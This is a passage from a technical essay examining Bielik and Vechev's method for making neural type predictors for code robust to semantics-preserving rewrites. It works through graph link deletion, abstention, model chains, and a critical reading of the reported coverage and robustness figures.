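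To prevent this, Bielik and Vechev let $\alpha$ use only a link's sort (syntax-tree, last-usage or returns-to) and the syntactic types of the nodes at its start and end. I'll call this triple a link kind. The rule is a list of link kinds to keep, and it applies to every program. It ignores the nodes' values, which Bielik and Vechev describe as regularization, a guard against fitting chance patterns in the training data.

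Ignoring values also affects robustness. Renaming `hex` to `color` or changing `substring(1)` to `substring(42)` changes values but no syntactic types or links, so the same links are kept. The new value can still affect a prediction if a remaining path leads from it to the predicted node, but it can't create a new path.

A structural edit can change the links between parts of the program. Replacing `radix` with `[radix, 7][0]` puts an array and an element access between the call and the identifier, so a chain of links of other kinds replaces the single link. If any of those kinds is missing from the list of kinds to keep, `radix` loses its path to the call. If all of them are on the list, the constant 7 may gain a path as well. Dead code that mentions `v` adds last-usage links, a kind the type predictor may well need to keep elsewhere.

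The rule is also coarse, because it can't keep the link between one call and its argument while deleting the same kind of link at another call.

### Relevance as a flow

With 100 kinds of link, there would be $2^{100}$ possible lists, far too many to test. Bielik and Vechev replace the condition on the loss with the condition that every node that matters to a prediction must keep a path to the predicted node.

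They measure how much a node matters with a gradient. The network represents each node's contents by a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $g_v$ be the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the embedding of node $v$. The node's score is

$$a_v=\frac{g_v}{\sum_u g_u}.$$

A high score means that a slight change to the node's embedding would change the loss a lot compared with the same change to other nodes' embeddings. The scores for one prediction add up to 1.

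The next step treats links as pipes. Each node whose score exceeds a cutoff becomes a source, which pumps in $100\,a_v$ units of flow, rounded down. The predicted node is the sink, where all the flow must end up. Pipes of the same kind $q$ have the same capacity $c_q$, and the aim is to buy as little capacity as possible:

$$\min\sum_q c_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le \text{flow}(u\to v)\le c_{q(u\to v)}$$

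with the further condition that nothing leaks: what a node receives plus what it supplies must equal what it sends on, and the sink has a negative supply. All quantities are whole numbers, so this is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem for which efficient solvers exist. The solver handles all training examples together. Once one example needs a capacity of 70 for some kind of link, every other example can send 70 units through links of that kind at no extra cost. Refinement then deletes every kind with zero capacity.

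Bielik and Vechev work through a graph with six nodes, using letters for syntactic types. The network makes a prediction at node 1. The gradient gives node 1 itself a score of 0.3 and node 6 a score of 0.7. A node needs no path to itself, so the encoding discards the 0.3. Node 6 supplies 70 units and node 1 has to absorb them. These are some of the links:

| Link | Kind | Flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
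| 6 → 3 | D to B | 70 | kept |
| 3 → 1 | B to A | 70 | kept |
| 5 → 2 | B to A | 0 | kept |
| 1 → 3 | A to B | 0 | deleted |
| 1 → 2 | A to A | 0 | deleted |

The 70 units flow from node 6 through node 3 to node 1. The solver assigns a capacity of 70 to the kind "D to B" and 70 to "B to A", for a total of 140. The link from node 5 to node 2 carries no flow, but it remains because it is also of the kind "B to A". It doesn't affect the prediction at node 1, since no remaining link leads out of node 2 towards node 1. But if the network also had to make a prediction at node 2, an edit at node 5 could affect that prediction.

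The flow problem only approximates the original one. Suppose two routes lead from a source to the sink, each with two links, and all four links are of different kinds. Sending 70 units down one route keeps two kinds, while sending 35 down each keeps all four. Both have an objective value of 140, so the solver may return the larger graph. The flow problem also doesn't limit path length, although a network that runs for five steps can't use information from six links away.

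### Train, refine, retrain

Deleting links changes what the network has to work with, so Bielik and Vechev alternate between refinement and training:

1. Train the network with the option to abstain, on unmodified programs. The accuracy target is slightly below the final one, because the aim is a quick estimate of which positions it can predict with high certainty.
2. Compute the gradient scores, solve the flow problem and get a list of link kinds to keep.
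3. If the list is no shorter than the last one, go to step 5. Otherwise delete the other links from all training programs.
4. Continue training the same network on the smaller graphs, this time adversarially, and return to step 2.
5. Set the threshold $h$ so that accuracy on the answered inputs matches the final target.

Adversarial training penalizes reliance on names that a rewrite can change, so the network may stop using some nodes. Their scores then fall, and the next refinement can delete their links. With fewer links, fewer rewrites can affect a prediction, which makes the next round of adversarial training easier. Bielik and Vechev also skip edits at nodes with no path to the predicted node, so the search uses its samples only on edits that could affect the prediction.

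The option to abstain helps because the condition on the loss covers all training examples, including the hard ones. The snippet doesn't determine the type of `radix`, so a network that has to answer will use any weak clue it can find, such as the parameter's name, the other argument or code elsewhere in the file, and each clue needs a path. If the network may abstain, it only needs enough information to recognise that the position is hard.

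The score formula weakens this argument a little. When the network puts almost all its probability on "abstain" and the payoff is close to 1, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. But dividing the scores by their total makes them add up to 1 anyway, so the position can require nearly as much flow as any other. Abstaining then reduces the number of links needed only if the scores are concentrated in a few nodes, belong to the predicted node itself, or are spread over so many nodes that each falls below the cutoff.

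### Stopping early

A network can also read less code by taking fewer steps. Bielik and Vechev add Adaptive Computation Time, a technique that Alex Graves published in 2016, to their graph transformer. After every step, each node computes a halting probability from its state, and it stops once these probabilities add up to nearly 1. If a node's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it stops after the third step. The last one counts only for the remaining 0.3, so the node's final state is

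$$0.2\,s^{(1)}+0.5\,s^{(2)}+0.3\,s^{(3)}.$$

Training adds a small penalty for each step, so nodes continue only if further steps improve the prediction enough. In Bielik and Vechev's experiments, half the nodes took fewer than three steps, so their states depended only on code at most two links away.

Halting gives less protection than deletion because a rename can change how far the network reads, but not which kinds of links are deleted. The halting probability depends on the node's state, which depends on names.

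The published version of the 2020 paper gives much weaker support than an earlier version did to the idea that a graph by itself makes a network robust. In the earlier version, the graph transformer with adaptive halting was robust on 54.86% of inputs, and the LSTM, which reads everything, on 4.18%. Bielik and Vechev attributed the difference to the smaller number of positions that each prediction depended on. In the published version, the figures are 47.4% and 44.9%, even though the evaluation searched 1,300 rewrites per input instead of 230. The odd sample run in Bielik and Vechev's code replicates the earlier result, with 4.19% robustness for the LSTM. I don't know why the LSTM's score rose so much in the published version.

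### Learning the links without a solver

Bielik and Vechev solve the flow problem with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and their code requires it even to evaluate a trained model. They also discuss learning the sparse graph end to end instead, without an external solver.

Deletion is hard to learn because it is all-or-nothing, while neural networks learn through small adjustments. A common solution is to multiply the messages on each link by a weight between 0 and 1 and add a penalty on the total weight. Training then lowers a weight whenever doing so barely increases the loss. This method has the advantage of judging links by their effect on the loss itself, instead of by a gradient score that approximates it. But a link with a weight of 0.01 still carries information that an attacker could exploit, so the weights of deleted links must be exactly zero for deletion to guarantee anything.

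### Checking every rename

If few nodes can still reach a prediction, it may be possible to test every rename instead of a sample. There are unlimited possible names, but the network has a fixed vocabulary. Networks usually treat all words outside their vocabulary as the same "unknown" word. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and one variable that can reach the prediction, 10,000 tests cover every rename. Two variables need about 100 million tests, and three need about a trillion.

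Some predictions need no tests. In Bielik and Vechev's illustration, the model predicts the type of `parseInt`'s result using only the facts that the node is a call, that the function's name is `parseInt` and that there are two arguments. It doesn't use the contents of the arguments. `parseInt` is a built-in function, so a harmless rename can't change its name, and the prediction doesn't depend on any other name.

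Enumeration works for renames and changed constants because these edits leave the graph intact. It can't cover structural edits because there are infinitely many of them. For cases with too many combinations, Bielik and Vechev point to interval bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's output for a whole set of inputs at once. In 2020, making this method precise and fast enough for realistic networks was an open problem.

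### When the gradient is wrong

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but a rename replaces an embedding entirely. This difference matters most when a program contains redundant clues. Suppose two clues have strengths $a$ and $b$, and the network's confidence is $\min(1, a+b)$. At $a=b=1$, either clue is enough by itself, so slightly changing one has no effect and both gradients are zero. Yet removing both clues would reduce the confidence to 0.

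*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) explains predictions with several methods, including integrated gradients, which handles this case better. It averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Here the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Both gradients are 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each clue gets a score of 0.5. Bielik and Vechev could use such scores in the same flow problem, but they would have to compute many gradients per example instead of one.

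The order of the training loop creates another risk. The first refinement happens before any adversarial training, so the scores come from a network that hasn't yet been trained to rely less on names. If the network identifies a variable as a string from its name, `hex`, and ignores how the code uses it, refinement may keep the path from the name and delete the path from the use. The loop never restores a link, so later adversarial training can make the network rely less on the name but can't bring back the evidence from the variable's use, and the network may have to abstain. Running adversarial training before the first refinement would reduce this risk, but it would take longer because the graphs would still be large.

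These errors mostly reduce the number of inputs the model answers and don't undermine the guarantee. A gradient score can be wrong about what a network relies on. But once a path is deleted, the retrained network can't depend on that code, even if the deletion was based on a poor score.

### Reading less is not the same as reading the right code

Refinement does not check that the surviving nodes are the ones that determine the type. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) developed a test of this kind for networks that detect bugs, in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They call a model signal-aware if it bases its predictions on the code relevant to the task.

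The test starts with a buggy program that the model correctly flags. An algorithm called delta debugging removes chunks of code, then smaller chunks, then single tokens. It keeps a deletion only if the program still compiles and the model still flags it. When no single token can be removed, a checker (mainly the static analyser Infer) looks for the original bug in what remains. If the bug is gone but the model still flags the program, the researchers conclude that the model relied on something other than the bug.

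In one example, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The network flags the program, but it also flags the reduced version, whose loop is empty and copies nothing.

Ordinary recall is the share of buggy programs that a model flags. Signal-aware recall counts only those whose reduced version still contains the bug. Suneja and colleagues tested a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a graph network on two synthetic datasets and one from GitHub projects. Each cell gives recall followed by signal-aware recall:

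| Dataset | Convolutional | Recurrent | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic) | 95.4% / 58.4% | 95.9% / 59.6% | 99.7% / 62.7% |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 99.9% / 77.0% | 98.6% / 76.0% | 99.9% / 76.8% |
| GitHub | 54.9% / 46.2% | 61.8% / 52.4% | 69.8% / 60.8% |

The graph network did no better than the other networks on Juliet and only slightly better on s-bAbI, so using a graph isn't enough to make a network rely on the right code. Ignoring names isn't enough either. The researchers replaced all variable and function names with fixed tokens for the convolutional and recurrent networks. This made both immune to renaming, but they still flagged many programs whose bug had been removed. A type predictor could likewise be robust to every rename while relying on an accidental pattern in the code's structure.

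Suneja and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on signal awareness. Delta debugging stops at a snippet from which no single token can be removed, but a smaller snippet without the bug might exist. It also couldn't shrink the programs behind 14% of the convolutional network's correct detections on Juliet, mostly because they needed Windows headers and didn't compile on the researchers' Linux machines. These programs still contain their bugs, which counts in the model's favour.

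The test can also be too strict. A false alarm on a strange, stripped-down program doesn't prove that the model flagged the original for the wrong reason. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) found that a language model detected vulnerabilities mainly by recognising safety patterns, such as boundary checks, and flagging code that lacked them. Such a model would probably flag the empty loop too, since it has no boundary check either. The test would count this as a failure, although looking for missing checks is a sensible way to find bugs.

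Pintore and colleagues compare the lines that most influence a transformer's prediction with the lines that contain the vulnerability, and report that lines without the vulnerability consistently influence the prediction. In their opening example, the model correctly flags a function whose fault is on line 4, but lines 3 and 5 influence the prediction most. I think this counts against the model less than it seems to, because whether a write overflows a buffer depends on the buffer's size, which the code may declare on another line.

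*Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) makes models more signal-aware by changing the training data, without restricting the inputs. The researchers shrank training programs with delta debugging, labelled each reduced version according to whether it still had the bug, and added it to the training set. This improved signal awareness by up to 4.8 times. Presenting the original programs from simplest to most complex during training improved it by up to 32%.

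This differs from adversarial training on label-preserving rewrites because some deletions change the correct label. The model trains on nearly identical programs with and without the bug, and has to learn what distinguishes them. Type prediction could use the same idea, since the TypeScript compiler can check whether a reduced program still determines the type.

### Restricting transformers

Refinement needs an explicit graph, and Bielik and Vechev note that it doesn't support recurrent networks. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, resemble graph networks. In each layer, a token's new state is a weighted average of information from other tokens, with attention weights that the model computes from the tokens' contents. Every token therefore has a link from every other token (or, in most language models, from every earlier one), and deleting a link means forcing its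 attention weight to zero.

By default, code models often focus on names. Earlier studies reviewed in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) found that attention favours identifiers and separators, and that names provide both real meaning and shortcuts. According to *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025), such spurious features cause part of the models' vulnerability to attack.

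Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, redirect a model's attention without retraining it. They measured how well four language models could judge whether a statement about a Java program's output was true. Renaming identifiers, adding dead code and disguising the control flow lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 76.5% to 64.0% on one benchmark. Their system, CodeSteer, uses static analysis to find the statements that can affect the printed value (the program's backward slice) and raises the model's attention to the tokens in those statements. They report this often restores accuracy to about its level on the original code.

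CodeSteer finds relevant code with handwritten rules about how values flow through a program, so it avoids the problems of gradient scores. But it only shifts the model's attention, and the model can still use the rest of the program. As a result, no edit is provably harmless, and there is no small set of nodes to check exhaustively. However, a mistake in the slice does less damage, because the model can still read a statement that the analysis missed.

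*SparseCoder* (Yang, Jakubowski and colleagues) comes closer to deletion. It processes source code with sparse attention, which lets each token attend to only some of the others, and learned pruning, which drops tokens altogether. Whether this protects against a rename depends on how the model picks the tokens to drop. If it uses attention scores, as learned pruning commonly does, a new name can change which tokens are kept.

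*LLMxCPG* (2025) uses a graph of the program to extract a slice and gives a language model only that slice to examine for vulnerabilities. An edit outside the slice can't affect the answer unless it changes the slice. The robustness test applied four semantics-preserving rewrites, including renaming, and the effect varied by dataset. On FormAI, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed bugs and false alarms) rose by 2.1%. However, the test rewrote the slices, not the programs they came from, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could edit the full program to make extraction omit the vulnerable code. Bielik and Vechev's rule prevents this kind of attack through renaming, because what it keeps doesn't depend on names.

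## A chain of models and the share of predictions it covers

A single model in Bielik and Vechev's system answers only 17 to 20% of inputs when the accuracy target is 1.00, which allows no mistakes on the inputs it answers. To raise this share, they train a second model on the inputs the first leaves unanswered, a third on those still left, and so on. Each new model can also use the types that earlier models predicted.

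### Train, annotate, remove, repeat

The algorithm puts the single-model loop of training and link deletion inside a second loop:

1. Train a model on all the examples in the training set.
2. Run it on those examples. If it abstains on every one, discard it and stop.
3. At each position where the model answers, write the type into the program.
4. Remove the answered examples from the training set and return to step 1.

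Step 4 shortens the list of positions to predict but leaves the code in place for later models to read. The annotation in step 3 either adds an attribute to the node or replaces an existing one, such as its value. If it replaces a variable's name, later models can't read the name at that node, so changing it there doesn't directly affect them.

On a new program, the models run in the same order. Model 1 makes predictions at the positions where it doesn't abstain, and the system adds them to the program. Model 2 then takes the annotated program as input and can predict or abstain at each remaining position. If all the models abstain at a position, the system makes no prediction there.

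In the algorithm, the length of the chain depends on the data, but the command in Bielik and Vechev's published code specifies eight models. Their eight-model chain may therefore have ended at that limit, and a longer one might have made predictions for a few more inputs.

### What a later model gains

In the `parseInt` snippet, the type of `v` depends on the call to its right. Suppose model 1 predicts "number" for the call, based on the function's name and the number of arguments, and abstains on `v`. Once the call is annotated as "number", model 2 can use the much more general rule that the left side of an assignment has the same type as the right side. This rule works for any variable and any function, whatever their names.

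A third model could do the same for the `v` in `v >> 16`, because a last-usage link joins it to the `v` in the assignment. Types then spread through the program one step at a time, much as they do in a handwritten static analyser. A single network could also carry information along this path, but it would have to jointly learn what `parseInt` returns and how assignments work, and keep every link from the function's name to the later use of `v`.

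Each model in the chain can also have its own list of link kinds. The type of the call doesn't depend on the arguments, so a model that predicts it can delete the links from the arguments to the call. A model that predicts the type of the second argument has to read that argument. If one model handles both, it either keeps links that let edits to the arguments affect its prediction for the call, or deletes links it needs to predict the argument's type. Bielik and Vechev write that a single model would therefore lose robustness or accuracy.

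Separate thresholds are another reason to expect a chain to answer more often than a single model. With a target of 1.00, one confident mistake raises a model's threshold, and the model then abstains on every correct prediction that scores lower. The next model has its own training and threshold, so the same mistake doesn't make it abstain on those predictions too. Comparing the coverage of one model with that of several doesn't isolate the effects of the annotations, the separate link lists and the new thresholds.

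### How a mistake spreads

During training, the algorithm annotates each answered position with the correct type. On a new program the correct types are unknown, so the algorithm has to use the models' own predictions as annotations. With a target of 1.00, predictions and correct types should be nearly identical on the training programs. They can differ on new programs, and the later models were trained only on correct annotations.

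For example, a program might define its own `parseInt` function that returns a string. If model 1 was trained only on the built-in function, it will probably predict "number". Model 2 then copies "number" to `v`, and model 3 copies it to the next use of `v`. The first mistake causes two more, even though models 2 and 3 applied a correct rule.

Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, studied the same problem in systems that attach several labels to one item, such as topics to a news article. In a classifier chain, each classifier decides on one label and receives the earlier labels as extra input. It trains on the true earlier labels but has to rely on predicted ones afterwards. If each prediction is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the classifier in position $j$ receives entirely correct labels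 with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^{j-1}.$$

For the type predictor, the exponent should be the number of annotations that a prediction depends on, which can be larger or smaller than the number of earlier models. Suppose a prediction depends on ten annotations. If each is wrong 12% of the time, which is typical of the networks that always answer, all ten are right only 28% of the time. If each is wrong 0.07% of the time, all ten are right 99.3% of the time. A chain of type predictors therefore makes sense only if the early models make very few mistakes. Senge and colleagues point out that the formula is optimistic, because a classifier with wrong inputs is more likely to be wrong itself.

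They measured the damage by training chains in 500 random label orders and comparing the classifier at each position with one that ignored the other labels. On two of three standard datasets, the chain did worse from the start, and the gap widened at later positions. On the third, it did better at the first few positions and worse later. In another experiment, on synthetic data with strongly related labels, chaining helped when there were few labels but not when there were more than 15.

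Earlier labels can help or mislead a classifier only if they are related to the label it is predicting. If they are unrelated, the classifier will mostly ignore them. The types in a program are closely related, since every assignment copies one. Annotations can therefore improve the predictions of a chain of type predictors a lot if they are correct, or worsen them a lot if they are wrong.

Abstention helps keep errors from spreading through the type predictor, because each model passes on only the answers it gives with high certainty. An ordinary classifier chain lacks this protection. Abstention also puts the easy predictions first. Senge and colleagues recommend that order, and *Classifier Chains* (2019), a review of the method, lists it among the strategies for limiting error propagation. An ordinary chain uses one order of labels for every item, whereas the order in the type predictor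 depends on certainty. Model 1 might therefore predict the type of a variable in one program, while model 4 predicts the type of a similar variable in another.

As a remedy, Senge and colleagues propose training each classifier on its predecessors' predictions instead of the true labels. This would change little here, because at a target of 1.00 the predictions on the training programs are already almost all correct. The later models would need to train on predictions for programs that the earlier models had not trained on, which would take more data or more training runs.

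Later predictions can also overwrite earlier ones. *TypeT5* (2023), a type predictor, writes its predicted types into the surrounding code in two passes. The first pass handles each piece of code before the code that uses it, and the second goes in reverse order, replacing the old types with new predictions. In Bielik and Vechev's chain, by contrast, an answer is final because each model only handles positions that earlier models left open. If model 1 is wrong about `parseInt`, no later model will correct it.

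### The cost of training in sequence

Model 2 uses model 1's answers, so its training can't start until model 1 is finished. Bielik and Vechev call this a disadvantage because training ten models takes ten times as long as training one. They suggest training several models in parallel at each step of the chain and combining them.

On the Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card that Bielik and Vechev used, the ordinary LSTM trains in about two minutes, while they say the full chain takes several hours. The chain takes longer partly because it has more models, and partly because each model also goes through adversarial training and at least one round of link deletion. Several hours on one card is still little compute, so training time is a weak objection at this scale. In a code editor, the delay at prediction time may matter more, since up to eight networks have to run one after another.

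### The programs and their labels

The 3,000 programs come from the GitHub projects used for DeepTyper. Bielik and Vechev removed TypeScript header files and any file with fewer than 100 or more than 3,000 tokens.

To find near-duplicates, they collected every sequence of three consecutive tokens in each file, ignoring comments and whitespace. The similarity of two files is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

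$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

They removed files with a similarity above 0.7, about 10% of the total. Two files with 100 distinct sequences each must share at least 83 to exceed that limit, since $83/117\approx0.71$.

The training, validation and test sets contain 1,000 programs each. There are 139,915 positions to predict in the training set, 223,912 in the validation set and 121,153 in the test set. Bielik and Vechev fixed a bug in DeepTyper's data processing. The bug had left some of the programmers' type annotations in the networks' input, which revealed answers.

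Unlike DeepTyper, their networks also predict the types of constants and intermediate expressions. For instance, `x + y` has three positions: `x`, `y` and the sum. They report that this improves performance because the network trains on the intermediate steps of type inference as well as the end results. Including them also adds many positions whose types are easy to predict, which affects how to interpret the coverage.

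The nine labels are very unevenly distributed. In Bielik and Vechev's training log, the catch-all label, which their code calls "unk", covers 62% of positions. Strings make up 22%, numbers 7%, booleans 4%, and the other five labels together 4%. The total in the log equals the size of the validation set, so the shares may not be exactly the same in the test set.

### Accuracy, robustness and coverage

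Bielik and Vechev trained chains of their graph transformer (GNT) and of the gated graph network (GGNN). They also continued each chain with one more model whose accuracy target was 0, so that the whole system answers every input. The table compares these with single networks that always answer:

| System | Coverage | Accuracy on answered inputs | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, seven models | about 30% | 99.93% | 99.98% |
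| GGNN, eight models | about 30% | 99.80% | 99.01% |
| GNT chain with a last model that always answers | 100% | 86.6% | 62.3% |
| GGNN chain with a last model that always answers | 100% | 87.7% | 67.0% |
| GNT, adversarial training only | 100% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| GGNN, adversarial training only | 100% | 86.1% | 57.9% |
| GNT, standard training | 100% | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| GGNN, standard training | 100% | 86.7% | 52.1% |

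The chains of seven and eight models are very accurate when they make a prediction. Their coverage is 10 to 13 points higher than a single model's, or about two points per extra model. Bielik and Vechev attribute the remaining mistakes to code structures that appeared in neither the training programs nor the rewrites. A wrong prediction on the custom `parseInt` function would be an example.

For the systems that always answer, the paper's main comparison is between the GGNN chain's 67.0% robustness and the 52.1% of standard training. Adversarial training alone reaches 57.9%, so the chain, abstention and link deletion together add about 9 points for the GGNN. They add about 12 for the GNT. The GGNN's accuracy also rises slightly, while the GNT's falls by 1.7 points compared with adversarial training alone.

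Putting the model with a target of 0 at the end limits the damage from its many mistakes, since no other model uses its answers. The algorithm also allows the target to be lowered gradually, using several models with targets between 1.00 and 0. Each of those would pass more mistakes to the next.

Attacks on the GGNN chain often succeed even with the last model. In the sample output that Bielik and Vechev published, the system gets 22,033 of 25,120 unmodified inputs right, but for 5,214 of those, at least one rewrite leads to a wrong answer. The remaining 16,819 are 67.0% of all inputs, which is the figure in the table.

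The total of 25,120 is surprisingly small, because the test set has 121,153 positions and the LSTM's sample run in the same instructions uses all of them. The percentages agree with the published ones, so the chain's results probably come from about a fifth of the test set. Bielik and Vechev also report that a single position is 0.01% of the inputs on which the GNT chain abstains, which supports this. If the total were 25,120, one position would be 0.006% of those inputs, which rounds to 0.01%. If it were 121,153, one position would be about 0.001%.

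If so, the GNT chain gave roughly 7,400 answers and got about five of them wrong. The chain and the single networks may also have been tested on different positions. At the test set's average of 121 positions per program, 25,120 positions would come from only about 200 programs, and positions in the same program tend to be similarly easy or hard. This probably doesn't explain a gain of 9 points, but differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

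An earlier version of the paper reported better results for the full method, with 39% coverage at 99.06% accuracy and 83.8% robustness for a system that always answers. The published evaluation used more rewrites, which could account for part of the drop in robustness to 67.0%.

### Two very simple baselines

A baseline program that answers "unk" everywhere would have an accuracy of 62% on the positions in the training log. Its robustness would also be 62%, because a label-preserving rewrite changes neither the correct label nor the program's answer. These figures are calculated from the log and are not test set results.

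This baseline is more robust than any individual network that Bielik and Vechev tested, with or without adversarial training. It is about as robust as the GNT chain with a last model, and only 5 points less robust than the GGNN chain. It is useless to a programmer because it never identifies a string or a number, and its accuracy is about 26 points below the GGNN chain's. But it makes a robustness of 67.0% much harder to interpret, because a network can raise its score by answering "unk" more consistently without becoming more reliable on the types an editor could use. Separate robustness figures for "unk" and the eight specific types would show whether this happened.

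Chains that abstain are meant to reach perfect accuracy, so a rule that predicts the types of literals and abstains everywhere else is a better baseline for them than always giving the same answer. Literals are constants written directly in the code, such as `16` or `"abc"`. The kind of literal determines the type, so replacing 16 with 42 still leaves a number. The log contains 29,204 literals, or 13% of all positions, and the LSTM gets 29,197 of them right after a single pass over the training data. A rule for literals would therefore have about 13% coverage with almost perfect accuracy and robustness, without a neural network.

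A single model's coverage of 17 to 20% is unimpressive compared with this rule. If literals are equally common in the test set and the model answers all of them, it adds only 4 to 7 points. Under the same assumptions, the chain's coverage of about 30% includes some 17 points from other positions, so the extra models at least double the number of answers that aren't literals. The chain would still answer only about a fifth of the positions that aren't literals.

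Other covered positions may be nearly as easy. A comparison such as `a < b` always produces a boolean, whatever the names and constants are. The log has no count of such expressions, but it shows the LSTM reaching 84% accuracy after one pass over the training data, compared with about 88% after full training, which suggests that easy positions are common.

Bielik and Vechev don't break coverage down by kind of position, so the share of literals and other easy expressions among the chain's answers is unknown. The share of "unk" answers matters too, because knowing only that a value's type is outside a list of eight is of little use to an editor. Programmers would benefit most from predictions of specific types for variables and parameters, and coverage there could be much lower than the overall 30%.

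## How often a rewrite forces the model to abstain

The chain of seven graph transformers (GNT) has a robustness of 99.98% even though it answers fewer than a third of inputs, because every abstention counts as a success. Bielik and Vechev also distinguish staying correct from only avoiding a wrong answer. They group the inputs by the chain's response to the unmodified program, then check its responses to the 1,300 rewrites.

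The GNT chain answers 29.3% of unmodified inputs correctly. Of these answers, 90.0% stay correct under every tested rewrite. For the other 10.0%, at least one rewrite makes the chain abstain, but none makes it answer wrongly. Its robust coverage is therefore 0.293 × 0.900, or 26.4%. The chain of gated graph networks (GGNN) answers slightly more unmodified inputs correctly (30.6%), but only 75.5% of those answers stay correct under every tested rewrite, so its robust coverage is 23.1%.

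As shares of all inputs, the results are:

| Response to the input | GNT chain | GGNN chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under every tested rewrite (robust coverage) | 26.4% | 23.1% |
| Correct at first, but some rewrite forces an abstention | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Correct at first, but some rewrite causes a wrong answer | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Abstains at first, and no rewrite causes a wrong answer | 70.6% | 68.3% |
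| Abstains at first, but some rewrite causes a wrong answer | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Wrong before any rewrite | 0.02% | 0.06% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%, mostly because of rounding. The published shares for the GGNN's correct answers also add up to 99.5%, a shortfall that could change its robust coverage by at most about 0.15 points.

So nearly three quarters of the GNT chain's robustness score comes from inputs where it abstains, either on the original or after a rewrite. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* similarly argues that earlier studies of image classifiers didn't adequately measure the downside of rejecting a slightly altered input.

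Forced abstention is probably more common among the answers a programmer would want than among all correct answers. Literals make up about 13% of positions and should be easy to predict whatever the rewrite. If the GNT chain answers all of them correctly and no rewrite makes it abstain on any, its forced abstentions all fall on the other 16.3% of inputs that it answers correctly. Rewrites would then force it to abstain on about 18% of those inputs, compared with 10% of all the inputs it answers correctly. For the GGNN chain, the same calculation gives 42% compared with 24%. These estimates are rough because the share of literals comes from the validation set.

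### Compared with networks that always answer

The robust coverage of a network that never abstains equals its robustness, so the earlier results for such networks are directly comparable. An ordinary GNT with standard training has a robust coverage of 47.4%, nearly twice that of the abstaining chain. The chain whose last model always answers has a robust coverage of 62.3%.

The last model therefore adds about 36 points, which means it is correct under every tested rewrite on roughly half of the inputs where the first seven models abstain or can be made to abstain. Many of those answers may be "unk", but the abstaining chain still withholds many answers that would have been correct and stable.

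In return, its users almost never see a wrong answer. With the last model added, 37.7% of inputs get a wrong answer, either as originally written or after at least one rewrite.

Which architecture is better also depends on whether the chain can abstain. The GGNN is more robust than the GNT in chains that always answer, but the GNT has higher robust coverage and far fewer wrong answers in chains that abstain.

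### Abstentions that turn into wrong answers

Rewrites can also turn an abstention into a wrong answer, as the rename in the `parseInt` snippet did for the parameter `hex`. This happens to the GGNN chain on 1.46% of the inputs where it abstains before the rewrite. Because the chain abstains so often, these cases make up 1.0% of all inputs. They account for nearly all of its robustness errors. If the evaluation used 25,120 positions, as the published log suggests, about 250 of them fail this way for the GGNN chain and only one for the GNT chain.

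On unmodified code, the GGNN chain is wrong on about 0.06% of all inputs. An attacker who chooses among the tested rewrites can raise this to about 1%, some sixteen times as much. That is still a small share, but these mistakes have certainty scores above a threshold meant to rule out mistakes.

A rewrite forces a chain of models to abstain only if it makes every model abstain, since a later model may supply the answer that an earlier one no longer gives. To cause a wrong answer, it only has to make one model confidently wrong while the earlier ones abstain, so a chain of eight models gives it eight chances. But a rewrite that makes model 1 abstain also removes the type annotation that model 2 would have read. For example, if the chain no longer labels the call to `parseInt` as a number, it may abstain on `v` as well.

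### Abstention alone does not make answers stable

The first version of the paper, from February 2020, includes an ablation (a test of a system with some of its parts removed) that the published version omits. For each system, the ablation reports the share of correctly answered inputs that stay correct under every tested rewrite, which I'll call the survival rate.

| System | Survival rate | Robust coverage |
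|---|---|---|
| LSTM, abstention only | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| GNT, abstention only | 14.44% | at most 14.4% |
| GNT, abstention and adversarial training | 28.94% | at most 28.9% |
| GNT, full method | 95.86% | about 37% |

The LSTM answers 8.51% of inputs correctly, so its robust coverage is 0.0851 × 0.0013, or about one input in 9,000. For the two middle rows, robust coverage can't exceed the survival rate, because a network can't answer more than 100% of inputs correctly. The full method has 39% coverage and 99.06% accuracy, and multiplying these by its survival rate gives a robust coverage of 37%.

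The LSTM answers less than a tenth of inputs correctly, and almost none of those answers stay correct across 230 rewrites, even though abstention should have left it with its safest answers. Its certainty score evidently predicted well which answers were correct on unmodified code, but not which would stay correct after an edit. Adding adversarial training to the GNT doubles the share of correct answers that stay correct, but more than two thirds still fail.

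A high survival rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a rule that answers only on literals would have a survival rate of nearly 100% with a robust coverage of 13%. The full method's robust coverage is 37%, which is higher than the other two GNT systems could reach even if they answered every input correctly, so it can't have improved just by keeping the easiest answers.

However, the full method in the last row both deletes links from the program graph and trains several models in a chain, so the ablation can't show how much of the increase from 28.94% to 95.86% comes from deletion. Annotations could raise the survival rate without any deletion, for example by replacing a variable's name with its type. Testing a chain of models that keeps every graph link, or a single model that deletes links, would separate the two effects. The published paper gives the coverage of a single model but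 not its survival rate.

### Two versions with different results

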